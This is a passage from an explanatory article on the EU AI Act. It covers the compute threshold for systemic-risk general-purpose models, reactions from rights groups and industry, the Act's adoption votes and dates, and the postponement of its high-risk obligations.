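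The law presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens:

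6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1 × 10^25

Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested the model, but it is only a rough sign of danger, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. The Commission can therefore add models below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model should not be included.

Rights groups and industry both criticised the deal. Amnesty International and other rights groups objected that police could still use live facial recognition and that people at borders had less protection than everyone else. Friedl and Gil Gasiola argue in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that decisions made at the very end of the process "squandered some of the Act's protective potential". The industry association DigitalEurope complained that rules for foundation models regulated a technology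 rather than its uses, and that companies would have to spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. DigitalEurope was right that the rules for models depart from the original design, but that design offered no good way to regulate a product without a fixed use.

### Adoption and postponement

The ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the final text on 2 February 2024. The Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Both support and opposition had grown since June 2023, and far fewer members abstained. The Council gave its final approval on 21 May, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

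The Act's bans applied from 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties because the standards bodies were late with the technical standards. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the Act. It wanted the duties to start once the standards and other support were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for. Under the adopted text, the duties for the uses in Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. A company that sells a city a program to score welfare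 recipients will therefore not be legally required to show that the program works consistently until six years after Rodríguez's briefing.
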